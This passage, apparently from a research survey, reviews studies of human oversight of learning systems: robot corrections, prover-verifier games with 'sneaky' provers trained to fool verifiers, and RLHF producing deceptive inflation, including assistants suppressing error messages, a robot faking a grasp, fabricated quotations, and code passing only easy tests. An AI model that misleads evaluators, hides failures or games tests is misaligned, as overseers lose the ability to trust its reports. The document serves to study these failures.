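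The most likely explanation is that the paper swapped the labels on two measures, the share of failures that people didn't correct and the share of uncorrected trials that were failures. Switching the labels back makes the numbers consistent, including when the first 4, 8, 16 or 32 trials are left out. The labels on the two measures of unnecessary correction appear to have been swapped too.

| | Weak robot, as printed | Strong robot, as printed | Weak robot, labels swapped | Strong robot, labels swapped |
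|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures that people didn't correct | 11.3% | 2.8% | 4.1% | 7.1% |
| Uncorrected trials that were failures | 4.1% | 7.1% | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected | 2.0% | 9.8% | about 6% | about 6% |

The two figures of about 6% come from the paper's counts of corrections.

With the labels swapped, the main finding reverses. People missed more of the strong robot's mistakes, as the researchers had first predicted, and made unnecessary corrections about equally often with both robots. The difference in missed corrections arose mostly while people were getting used to the robot. Without the first eight trials, the miss rates are 3.1% for the weak robot and 4.0% for the strong one, which isn't a significant difference.

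The gap between 11.3% and 2.8% then comes mostly from how often each robot failed, not from how people judge competence. The weak robot failed far more often, so failures made up a larger share of the trials people left uncorrected. Suppose people missed 5% of failures and corrected 6% of successes with both robots. About 14% of the weak robot's uncorrected trials would still be failures, compared with 2% of the strong robot's.

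The timing of corrections, which the labels don't affect, still gives some support to the idea that people demand more of a competent robot. For both legible and predictable motion, people corrected the strong robot earlier, when 14% to 16% of the path was left instead of 4% to 5%.

But the researchers treated all 1,950 corrections as independent, although each person made 32 or 33 on average. If a fifth of the variation in timing came from lasting differences between people, those corrections would carry only about as much information as 267 independent ones. Also, with the labels swapped, about 17% of corrections of the strong robot were unnecessary, compared with 2% for the weak one. People who grab the arm needlessly may well do so early, which would raise the strong robot's average even if people judged its real mistakes no more strictly.

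### Should a weak robot explore more?

Wang and colleagues advise designers to let a weak robot explore more and a strong one less. They reason that people tolerate odd behaviour from a robot that often makes mistakes but interrupt a competent one as soon as it deviates.

The timing results fit this advice. If people let a weak robot carry on longer, more of its trials will run to the end, and it will see what its actions lead to. But neither robot in the experiment explored. Their failures were planned movements to the wrong place, and supervisors might react differently to a robot that tries three grips on the same block. The experiment also didn't measure learning, so it can't show whether more or less exploration would have helped either robot.

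The advice may still be right for a reason that has nothing to do with supervisors. A weak robot has more to discover.

The researchers also suggest that a competent robot might occasionally make harmless mistakes on purpose, so that people expect less of it and interrupt less often. That would mislead supervisors about what the robot can do. And if people made unnecessary corrections equally often with both robots, there is no reason to think these mistakes would save them any work.

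### Missed and unnecessary corrections as training data

A robot that learns from corrections may also treat a trial without one as an example of correct behaviour. This is why Wang and colleagues consider a missed correction more harmful than an unnecessary one. If a person lets the arm put a red square in the blue hole, the robot records a failure as a success and becomes more likely to repeat it. Needlessly grabbing an arm that was heading for the red hole wastes some effort, but the square normally still ends up in the red hole, so the robot still gets a good example.

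How reliably a supervisor's silence indicates success depends on how often the robot fails, as well as on how alert the supervisor is. With the labels swapped, people caught about 96% of the weak robot's failures, but roughly one in nine of the trials they left alone was still a failure, and a robot that copied all of those trials would copy the failures too. The researchers recommend being more sceptical of silence when the robot is competent, but with the labels swapped, their data support being more sceptical when it is weak.

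Unnecessary corrections can do damage because some methods treat an intervention as a sign that whatever came before it was wrong. RLIF, which Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) used as a comparison in *Q-OIL*, gives a negative reward to the states just before a person takes over. A person who grabs the arm needlessly therefore teaches the robot to avoid a good approach.

An unnecessary correction also deprives an exploring robot of information. If a person takes over halfway through a new grip that would have worked, the robot collects no evidence that it works. When a person misses a needed correction, the robot at least records the result, which is useful if another signal shows that the result was bad.

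### What robots learn from real corrections

Teegavarapu and colleagues had eight people supervise a simulated robot arm while it was learning three tasks. The participants could take over when they saw fit, and did. The researchers used a separately trained policy to estimate how good each action and situation was.

The quality of the robot's current action hardly predicted whether a person would step in. People stepped in when the robot had made little progress over the preceding steps. This is a problem for a robot that explores, because its trials will often look like a lack of progress. Making its goal clear wouldn't necessarily help, since a supervisor can know exactly which peg the arm is reaching for and still lose patience.

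People's corrections were often worse than what the reference policy would have done, and they tended to differ from what the robot eventually learned to do. For instance, a person might guide the arm to grasp an object from the left while the robot was learning to grasp it from the right. The researchers point out that supervisors can't see the robot's whole policy. A robot that showed which approach it was learning might therefore get more useful corrections, but its policy would have to be legible as well as its goal.

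Their own method, Q-OIL, mostly treats corrections as hints about where to explore. It adds a bonus b to the reward for each step that the person controls, and keeps two estimates of an action's value:

task estimate: r + γ · Q_task(next)

optimistic estimate: r + b + γ · Q_task(next)

The robot chooses actions using the optimistic estimate. The future value in both formulas comes from the task estimate, so the bonus doesn't spread to earlier steps. With a single estimate, the bonus would spread, so if b is 0.5 and γ is 0.9, the mistake that made the person take over would gain 0.45 in value, and the robot could learn to get into trouble to be rescued. As people step in less often, the bonus loses its influence, and the robot goes back to pursuing the task reward.

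Four people then tested six learning methods on two simulated tasks. Robots using Q-OIL succeeded more often than robots using the other methods and needed fewer interventions. On a real arm, with one person supervising, success rates were 10% to 50% higher and human effort was almost 30% lower. So a robot can learn well from mediocre corrections if it doesn't copy them too closely. This might be an easier way to deal with poor supervision than changing how the robot moves.

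The 2026 study by Wang and colleagues also measured what a system can learn from corrections, but it used recordings. Their model used where a person first gripped the arm and which way they pushed to predict where they wanted the shape to go. Adding when the person stepped in made the predictions more accurate, except when the analysis included the very latest corrections. A robot could use these predictions to start helping before the person has finished pushing.

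Neither of these studies compared legible motion with ordinary motion, and apparently nobody has yet made that comparison with a robot that learns under supervision and measured what it learned. An experiment could give two groups of supervisors the same learning robot, with legible motion in one group and predictable motion in the other, and test the robots without supervision after the same amount of practice. It would need to record how many corrections each robot received. Legible motion could lead to fewer corrections because people understand the robot better, or because a robot that looks purposeful makes them less watchful.

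## What does checkable reasoning cost a language model?

Someone reading a language model's solution to a math problem often can't see whether the answer is right and has to judge it from the working. Developers can train a model to write working that is easier to check, but in the first experiment to measure the trade-off, the model then got fewer answers right. Researchers call this loss of performance the *legibility tax*.

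### Correct answers, unreadable working

A language model's *chain of thought* is the reasoning it writes before its answer. One way to train a model is to reward correct final answers and ignore what the chain of thought contains. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero this way, as described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model earned one reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning between the right markers, but neither depended on the content of the reasoning. DeepSeek suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit the model's exploration.

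R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each question, and training reinforced each one according to its

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation

with the average and standard deviation taken over the 16. If 4 of the 16 are correct and all of them use the markers properly, each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. As with any outcome reward, the quality of the working makes no difference.

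Training can even favour reasoning that is harder to read. Suppose one attempt at a problem gives the right answer 70% of the time. If the model instead makes three independent attempts within one solution and takes the majority answer, it will be right about 78% of the time. Training will therefore reinforce the longer solution more often, although it is more tiring to read.

R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. Its reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese partway through.

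In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tested whether people can still check solutions like these. They trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on grade-school word problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. The model began to solve each question in several ways. Later in training, its solutions became largely unintelligible, though they still reached correct answers.

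The researchers showed paid contractors solutions from before and during this training, about half of them correct. The contractors had 45 seconds to judge each one, without scratch paper or a calculator. They could reliably tell right from wrong in the solutions from before training, but were slower and less accurate on solutions from later in training. The decline was steepest on questions that the model often got wrong, which is where checking matters most.

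The 45-second time limit probably accounts for some of the decline. A person reading 250 words a minute gets through fewer than 190 words in that time, and may not reach the end of a solution that works through the problem three times. The experiment can't show how many mistakes the contractors would have avoided with more time.

### A game between provers and a verifier

Kirchner and colleagues then trained the model to write checkable solutions, using a small language model in place of the human judge. They adapted the *prover-verifier game*, which Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021. The small model, called the *verifier*, scores how likely a solution is to be right. The large model, called the *prover*, is prompted to be either helpful or sneaky. A helpful prover is rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and a sneaky prover is rewarded for wrong solutions that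 the verifier scores highly.

The game aims for two properties:

- *Completeness*: the helpful prover's solutions are always correct, and the verifier accepts them.
- *Soundness*: the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write.

A verifier would fail on soundness if it accepted everything and on completeness if it rejected everything. Kirchner and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the game reaches equilibrium exactly when both properties hold. The proof assumes the prover could be any function from problems to solutions. No real model is that flexible, so in practice the researchers looked for high rates of both soundness and completeness.

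They split the problems into two halves, one for each player, and trained in rounds:

1. The verifier starts from its original state and learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones. Its examples come from the untrained prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds.
2. The prover also starts from its original state. Reinforcement learning trains it in both roles against the new verifier.
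3. The round ends when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as highly as the helpful prover's correct ones.
4. The prover's new solutions join the verifier's examples for the next round.

Nothing else carries over between rounds. Each new verifier learns from the tricks that fooled the earlier ones.

The prover's reward depends on how far a solution's score is above or below the average for the same problem. Suppose the verifier gives four solutions scores of 3, 1, 0 and −2, for an average of 0.5:

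| Solution | Score minus average | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | +2.5 | +2.5 | −2.5 |
| B, wrong | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| C, correct | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| D, wrong | −2.5 | −1 | −1 |

An above-average solution gets a reward equal to its margin over the average if it suits the prover's role, and an equal penalty if it doesn't. Any other solution gets −1, whether it is right or wrong. A helpful prover therefore gets a lower reward for the correct solution C than for the wrong solution B. If C used a valid method that the verifier couldn't follow, the prover would learn to avoid that method. MONA has a similar drawback, because it discards good strategies whose value the overseer can't see.

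Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first. The helpful prover earned the verifier's score only for correct solutions and the sneaky prover only for incorrect ones, and any other solution got −2. Training went worse, and the two provers wrote in such different styles that a very small model could tell them apart throughout training. The researchers suspect that the verifier then learned to recognise the styles instead of finding mistakes.

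### What the game gained, and what it lost

With the original reward, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool each new verifier, and its mistakes became subtler. One early solution discussed the meaning of the word "lemonade" at length. A later one worked out how two flatmates should split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, using paint that costs $50 a gallon and covers 400 square feet per gallon. Its only mistake was giving 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it rounded up to four gallons instead of three and got $100 per flatmate instead of $75.

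In the main human study, 75 contractors made nearly 16,000 judgements. The helpful prover became more accurate from round to round of the game, and the contractors checked its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, people could check its solutions only about as well as those the model wrote before reinforcement learning, but many more of the solutions were correct.

The model trained only for correctness still got more answers right, 80% compared with 60% for the helpful prover (Kim and Lee, 2026, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*). By this measure, the legibility tax doubled the share of wrong answers from 20% to 40%.

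Some of that may be due to the experiment's design. One network played both roles, so half of its training rewarded wrong answers. The helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, and Kirchner and colleagues suspect the shared network was the cause. They also required one text to serve as both the model's working and its explanation. They could have compared the helpful prover with an earlier version of the correctness-only model that was less accurate but easier to read, although they know of no principled way to choose one.

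The results also depended on the verifier's size. The game worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training was unstable and some solutions degenerated into endlessly repeated statements about introducing useful notation. With a verifier as large as the prover, the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to read, and the verifier didn't become harder to fool.

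Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a very small verifier may be unable to check solutions. They also suggest that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier much like itself. They acknowledge that better training settings might have helped at both extremes. It isn't clear where a human checker would fall on this scale.

There is weaker evidence that people also found the sneaky prover's later solutions harder to judge. It comes from a pilot study with ten contractors, which the researchers describe as potentially flawed. The contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could explain why they got worse at spotting mistakes. Practice can't explain it, because it should have made them better.

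### Rewarding convincingness alone

In another variant, the prover had no roles and its reward was the verifier's score. The wrong solution B would then always earn more than the correct solution C. Kirchner and colleagues call this *iterative Goodharting*, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes unreliable once people target it. It resembles training on human approval, except that a small model gives the approval.

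Each round continued until fewer than 20% of the prover's answers were correct. By then the prover had learned to write solutions that scored well but were mostly wrong, and these became examples for the next verifier. The verifiers generally became harder to fool over the rounds, and some resisted the prover for all 8,000 training steps.

Contractors' accuracy in judging the solutions, however, didn't differ significantly across three successive rounds. This result also comes from the flawed pilot, so it is only weak evidence that the variant doesn't help people. It does show that a verifier can become harder to fool without a clear sign that the prover's solutions became easier for people to check.

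### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues suggested using one model to find the answer and another to turn its working into a readable proof. Kim and Lee tried this by training a *solver* only for correctness, freezing it, and then training a *translator* to rewrite its solutions for a small verifier. The solver can explore any way of reasoning that works, but the overseer reads the translator's version instead of the solver's own working.

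The translator also has two roles. A faithful translator earns reward for a convincing solution that ends in the solver's answer. A sneaky translator sees the true answer and earns reward for a convincing solution that ends in a different answer. Kim and Lee also removed correctness from the definition of completeness, which now only requires the verifier to accept correct solutions. A system can then be checkable even if it gets many problems wrong.

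They tested four models on 1,024 grade-school problems:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver's solutions after translation | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

Translation almost eliminated the loss of accuracy, changing the outcome on about one problem in a thousand. The translator had little opportunity to lose accuracy because its prompt included the solver's final answer and told it to end with that answer, which it did 99.8% of the time. The 56.9% figure therefore shows that the translator copied answers reliably, but doesn't show that its reasoning supported them.

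In one of Kim and Lee's examples, a library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the task is to find the total. After eight rounds of training, the faithful translator worked out 42 and 126, then answered 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator went through the same two steps and answered 126. A reader has to add 42 and 126 to see which answer is right.

When the solver is wrong, as it was on 43% of the problems, a faithful translator has to argue for a wrong answer. Kim and Lee acknowledge that both roles then amount to tricking the verifier. Their training reward is meant to discourage this by penalizing a convincing translation according to how far its score is above the average. But a translation with a below-average score gets a fixed −2. With four translations in each group, the penalty for a convincing one can't exceed about 1.7, so an unconvincing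 translation still gets the larger penalty.

Kim and Lee ran no human study. They observed that the translations generally became shorter and better structured, which may or may not make them easier to check. Their models were also small: the solver and translator had 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and the verifier had 1.5 billion. The experiment doesn't show whether a translator could make a much longer or stranger solution readable.

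The 22.3% for the ordinary game may overstate the benefit of translation. The prover in that game scored 35 points below the solver, compared with 20 points in the original experiment. It had to write its proof straight away, while the translator was given the solver's working. Kim and Lee say this could be another main cause of the tax. They also stopped training the ordinary prover after four rounds instead of eight, because its sneaky version could no longer match the helpful one's scores. A fairer baseline would let the prover reason in private first and then train only the proof for checkability.

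Translation requires the system to write every solution twice, which the accuracy figures don't measure. For many uses, the extra work would matter little.

A more basic limitation is that a translation may not show how the solver found its answer. The translator is prompted to keep the same reasoning, but its reward depends only on the final answer. If the solver guessed correctly, the translator could supply a proper derivation that the solver never used. This matters to someone who wants to know how the solver works, not just whether its answer is right. But the method puts no pressure on the solver's own chain of thought, so it avoids the risk that training will teach the solver to hide its reasoning.

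### Keeping the reasoning in one language

DeepSeek took a simpler approach with R1, the successor to R1-Zero. It added one more term to the reward:

language consistency = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought

If 300 words in a 2,000-word chain of thought are in Chinese when they should be in English, the term is 0.85.

To measure how this term affects performance, DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. Without the term, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. Training with it kept the language consistent, with comparable performance in mathematics and slightly worse performance in coding.

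Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) give scores for each stage of R1's development in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the journal version of the work. Accuracy on AIME fell from 77.9% for R1-Zero to 59.0% for the first intermediate version of R1. The researchers attributed the drop to the small number of readable examples they had used to start R1's training, and the finished R1 reached 79.8%. It still scored lower than R1-Zero on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, at 78.8% against 88.1%. The two models differed in too many ways to attribute that gap to the language term, so the test with the smaller model is better evidence of how that term affects accuracy.

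The model loses little by meeting this standard, but the standard is low. Fluent nonsense in English gets a full score, and a model can raise its score by padding. Adding 1,000 English words to the example above would raise its score from 0.85 to 0.90 without removing any of the Chinese.

### Reasoning that other models can finish

Reasoning should be easier to follow if someone else can continue it from partway through and reach the same conclusion. Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) reward a model for this in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*. A *speaker* model writes its reasoning and an answer. The researchers cut the reasoning off after 25%, 50% and 75% of its lines, and three *listener* models continue from each cut. The speaker's reward is the number of these nine attempts that reach the speaker's answer.

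The reward is the number of attempts that reach the same answer, whether or not that answer is right, so a wrong answer that eight attempts reach earns more than a right answer that three reach. When this was the only reward, accuracy across four sets of reasoning problems fell by an average of 3.2 points for one speaker, Qwen3-14B, and 2.2 points for another, Phi-4.

Adding a reward for correct answers didn't solve the problem. The listener reward rose more slowly than it did without the correctness reward, which hardly rose at all. Sivakumaran and colleagues conclude that the two rewards conflict. Their weights may also have contributed, since a correct answer added only 3 points while the listeners could add as many as 9.

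The researchers had more success training for the two aims separately. After the listener training, they trained the speaker to give correct answers, using a method that did not directly correct its reasoning. Final accuracy was 1.8 points above the original for Qwen3-14B and 1.5 points above for Phi-4.

The legibility tax, however, is the gap between a legible model and one trained only for correctness. The researchers also trained correctness-only models, which did better still. Averaged over the four sets of problems, the legible Qwen3-14B was about 1 point behind its correctness-only counterpart, and the legible Phi-4 was about 1.5 points behind.

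An AI rater gave Qwen3-14B's reasoning an average legibility score of 93.2 before training, 91.1 after correctness-only training and 94.1 after the full method. The differences are small, and the study didn't test whether people would notice them. With the full method, the model also used fewer phrases such as "hold on", which models often use when they abandon one approach for another. That makes the reasoning easier to follow, but too little backtracking could stop a model from recovering from a bad start.

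The listeners in that study were about as capable as the speaker, and one of them was the same model. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) studied whether much weaker models can use a strong model's reasoning. They collected 84,396 chains of thought from 12 models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school admission puzzles. For the problems that all 12 models had solved, they gave two small models longer and longer beginnings of each chain of thought and recorded how often the small models reached the right answer. The strong model's *transfer utility* is this success rate averaged over all the lengths.

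The most accurate of the 12 models, GPT-OSS-120B, answered 81% of the questions correctly but ranked 11th on transfer utility. Roytburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy and transfer utility tend to diverge, and report a correlation of −0.39. Their conclusion seems too strong. Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for transfer utility, and DeepSeek-R1 ranked fourth and third. The paper's overall rankings give a correlation of only about −0.17, which is indistinguishable from zero with 12 models. The study also compares finished models, so it can't show how much accuracy a model would lose if developers trained it for transfer utility.

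Length correlated more strongly with transfer utility, at 0.68, so models that wrote more tended to help the weak models more. OpenReasoning-32B, which ranked second, wrote an average of 5,716 tokens (words and parts of words). A person would need about 15 minutes to read that much, which is too long for a contractor who has 45 seconds.

Roytburg and colleagues also tested whether reasoning from models with high transfer utility is easier to check. They had weak models judge whether chains of thought were correct, including some with planted mistakes. In mathematics, the weak models raised far fewer false alarms about models with high transfer utility and caught somewhat more of the mistakes in their reasoning. On the law-school puzzles, they raised fewer false alarms but didn't catch more mistakes. In science, transfer utility was no longer linked to easier checking once the researchers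 allowed for length. Their explanation is that a weak model can redo a step of algebra but can't supply a scientific fact it doesn't know.

Developers are unlikely to get this kind of legibility by accident. In tests, three reward models gave scores almost unrelated to transfer utility when all the answers were correct.

### What each method counts as legible

These studies all measure something that one could reasonably call legibility, but their costs aren't directly comparable because they ask for different things:

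| Study | Reasoning is legible if... | Measured cost in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues | a weaker judge accepts it when right and rejects it when wrong | about 20 points |
| Kim and Lee | the same, but the system may get problems wrong | 0.1 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | it stays in one language | slight, in coding only |
| Sivakumaran and colleagues | similar models can finish it and reach the same answer | about 1 to 1.5 points |
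| Roytburg and colleagues | weaker models can use part of it to reach the right answer | not measured |

The sneaky paint solution shows how much these definitions differ. DeepSeek's language term would give it full marks because it is entirely in English. If the solution were cut off just after the faulty division, listeners might well continue from 3.25 gallons and reach $100 each, and the speaker would earn a reward for being easy to follow. Transfer utility wouldn't count the solution, because it covers only correct ones. Of the methods here, only the prover-verifier games train a judge to reject it.

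Kirchner and colleagues are also the only ones with evidence from people. They trained their model to satisfy a small verifier, and contractors given 45 seconds then found its solutions easier to check than those of a model trained only for correctness. The result could have turned out otherwise, because small models can benefit from explanations far too long for a person in a hurry. But the evidence comes from grade-school arithmetic, and a contractor could have solved most of the problems without help.

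## Can training on human judgement teach a learner to look good rather than be good?

Yes, and it happened in an early experiment with the method. OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots by repeatedly showing a person two short clips and asking which was closer to the goal. One robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these choices. But OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) also describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects and instead learned to block the camera's view of the object with its hand, so that it looked as if it had a grip.

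The robot misled the evaluator without intending to. It started by moving at random, the evaluator preferred clips in which it seemed to be holding the object, and training made those movements more common. In a flat image, a hand in front of an object looks much like a hand around it, and the robot was presumably more likely to put its hand in front of the object by chance than to grasp it. Dragan and colleagues built a planner for deceptive motion that used a model of the observer, but this robot only needed an evaluator who couldn't judge depth.

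OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to see. That worked because someone had noticed the trick and knew what the evaluator was missing.

### True return and perceived return

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out what RLHF teaches a learner when the person judging it sees only part of what happens. Each run has a true return, which is what it is worth to that person, and a perceived return, which is that person's estimate of the true return from what they saw. The estimate averages the true returns of all the runs that could have produced what they saw, weighted by how likely they think each one is.

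Ordinary RLHF assumes that the person saw everything, so it treats the return they perceived as the true return and trains the learner to maximise it.

The person can be wrong about a run in two directions:

overestimation error = max(0, perceived return − true return)

underestimation error = max(0, true return − perceived return)

Here is a simplified version of one of the paper's examples. An assistant installs some software for a person who sees only the log. A successful installation is worth 10 if it leaves no message in the log and 9 if it fills the log with detail, because the person would rather not read it. Skipping the installation is worth 0 and also leaves no message. When the log is silent, the person believes with probability p that the installation succeeded, so silence has a perceived return of 10p. With p at 0.6, the assistant's options look like this:

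| | True return | Perceived return | Overestimation | Underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install quietly | 10 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Install with a long log | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Skip the installation | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

RLHF trains the assistant to write the long log because its perceived return, 9, is the highest. The same happens whenever p is below 0.9, and the person loses 1 in real value each time.

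A policy shows *overjustification* if it has a lower average underestimation error and a lower true return than the best policy. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who meets an advisor for one hour a week. The student could explain the week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the meeting planning what to do next, but uses the whole hour to show how much work they did.

The other failure is *deceptive inflation*, in which a policy has both a higher average overestimation error and a higher perceived return than the best policy. The robot hand is an example. "Deceptive" doesn't imply intent on the learner's part, since the definition only compares averages.

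### Why one of the two must occur

Lang and colleagues prove that if RLHF produces a policy that looks best but isn't, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof uses the fact that, for any policy,

average overestimation − average underestimation = perceived return − true return

Suppose one policy looks best and a different one really is best. The one that looks best has a higher perceived return and a lower true return, so the right-hand side is larger for it, and the left-hand side must be too. Its overestimation must therefore be higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its underestimation must be lower, which is overjustification. In the table, the right-hand side is −4 for the quiet installation and 0 for the long log. The whole difference comes from underestimation, which falls from 4 to 0.

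The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The same events always look the same to the person.
- The person chooses between runs according to the Bradley–Terry formula, using perceived returns.
- Training has unlimited comparisons and finds the policy with the highest perceived return.
- The way the person interprets what they see doesn't change with the learner's policy.

The person can otherwise hold any beliefs, including badly mistaken ones. Real people don't choose this neatly, but Lang and colleagues expect the problems to be at least as bad in practice.

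The last assumption matters most for legibility. If the person knew the learner's exact policy and reasoned perfectly, the average perceived return would equal the true return, and no policy could look better than it was. For example, p would be 1 if the person knew that the assistant always installs quietly, and 0 if they knew that it always skips. Making the policy legible would therefore remove the incentive to mislead. The paper calls this case unrealistic, and a person who has to infer the policy from a few logs knows much less about it than this case assumes.

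The theorem provides a way to classify failures, including the less obvious one in which the learner gives the person accurate information that isn't worth what the learner gives up to provide it. The proof is nearly routine, and the theorem can't be used to predict how large the errors will be or how often the policy that looks best differs from the best one.

### Neither trust nor suspicion solves the problem

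A more trusting person doesn't get a better assistant. If p is above 0.9 in the example, silence looks better to that person than the long log. But a quiet installation looks exactly the same as no installation, so training gives the assistant no reason to install anything.

The outcome is worse if the installation can fail where the person can see it. Suppose it fails one time in ten, leaves an error message, and is then worth 0. With p at 0.95, skipping the installation has a perceived return of 9.5. Installing quietly has a perceived return of 0.9 × 9.5 = 8.55, because the person sees an error one time in ten. The assistant learns to skip, and the person gets nothing while believing they almost certainly got something worth 10. This is deceptive inflation. By the paper's definitions it is also overjustification, because skipping removes a small underestimation error of 0.45, even though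 the assistant hasn't tried to justify anything to the person.

No rating of silence would make this assistant install quietly. If the rating is positive, skipping always earns it, while installing quietly earns it only nine times in ten. If the rating is zero or negative, the long log is better, with a perceived return of 8.1. Lang and colleagues use a similarly structured example to show that a person can't always fix the problem by choosing differently.

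In another of their examples, the assistant has to install CUDA, software for running programs on graphics chips, and can suppress error messages. Success is worth 10, a visible failure −5, and a hidden failure −6, because the person dislikes having errors hidden from them. If there is no message, the assistant either hid a failure or never tried, and not trying is worth 0. A person who thinks the two are equally likely values silence at −3, which is better than the −5 for an honest error message, so the assistant learns to suppress errors. The assistant would do better by showing errors only if the person were more than 83% sure that silence meant a hidden failure.

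Strong suspicion causes a different problem. Suppose the installation has only a 10% chance of success. Trying is then worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.5, so the assistant should not try. But a person who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure gives silence a perceived return of −5.4. The assistant therefore turns error messages on and attempts an installation that will probably fail, because that looks better than doing nothing.

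### Modelling what the person can't see

If the training method were given what the person could see and how they interpreted it, it could correct for this. In the first example, suppose the method is given that p is 0.6 and that skipping is worth 0. The person's choices show that they rate silence at 6, which is 60% of the value of a quiet installation, so a quiet installation is worth 6 / 0.6 = 10. This is more than the 9 for the long log, so the assistant learns to install quietly.

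Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated people in four versions of the two installation tasks. The second task is to install NumPy, a package for numerical work. "Trust" is the probability that silence means success.

| Task | Best policy | Ordinary RLHF | RLHF that models what the person can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% chance of success, 50% suspicion | Install with errors visible | Hide errors | Hide errors |
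| CUDA, 10% chance of success, 90% suspicion | Don't try | Install with errors visible | Don't try |
| NumPy, 50% chance of success, 90% trust | Install quietly | Don't try | Install quietly |
| NumPy, 50% chance of success, 10% trust | Install quietly | Install with a long log | Install quietly |

The corrected method found the best policy in three cases out of four. It failed in the first case because a successful CUDA installation produces the same message whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors. The method can learn only the average value of those two outcomes from the person's choices. If the person thinks they are equally likely, values of 10 and 10 lead to the same choices as values of 4 and 16. A method that assigns 4 to success without suppression and 16 to success with it will teach the assistant to suppress errors, and more comparisons will not correct this.

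The second case has the same ambiguity, but the method still found the best policy, which the researchers attribute to luck. The NumPy task has no such ambiguity, because the value of skipping can be worked out from runs the person can see, and the value of a quiet installation follows from that.

The correction also requires a good estimate of what the person believes. If the method used a p of 0.7 when it was really 0.6, it would value the quiet installation at 6 / 0.7 ≈ 8.6 and go back to the long log. The paper proves that, when there is no ambiguity, small errors about the person's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. But a small error can still change the policy when two options are close in value.

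These are tiny environments with simulated people whose beliefs the researchers wrote down. Nobody could write down what a real person believes about every possible state of a computer. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only the features a person cares about, or letting the person question the learner about what happened. Questioning works only if the learner's answers are reliable.

### People were more likely to accept wrong answers after RLHF

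Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a model only for convincing a small verifier, and the model learned to write high-scoring solutions that were mostly wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing to people.

On the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one that had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments and one that had learned from general preferences between chatbot answers. On the programming task, a model wrote solutions to difficult problems. A pilot study had found that people checked each program with 2.4 simple tests on average, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. Each problem had 34 tests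 on average, so a program could fail nearly all of them and still earn the full reward.

They then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge answers from before and after training, without telling them which were which. The readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes and could run the programs. The false positive rate is how often people accepted a wrong answer, measured on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

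| Task and reward | False positive rate before | After | All judging errors before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

False positives rose by 24.1 points on reading with the task's own reward model, and by 18.3 points on programming. People's overall approval of the answers rose by 6 to 14 points, while correctness barely changed. In the first row, people ended up judging answers worse than chance.

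The evaluators don't seem to have become lazy. The readers used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the task and reward, made more errors after the model was trained, so a few gullible people can't explain the result. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning alone.

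The trained reading model was better at inventing evidence than the untrained model. On one question about academic publishing, it made up a quotation full of economic statistics, and the evaluator agreed because of them. It also argued more consistently. The untrained model sometimes began by defending one option and finished by defending the other, which revealed the mistake.

The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching. People who couldn't follow a program relied on running tests, and the trained model's programs were good at passing simple ones. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but programs like it typically failed the first test people ran.

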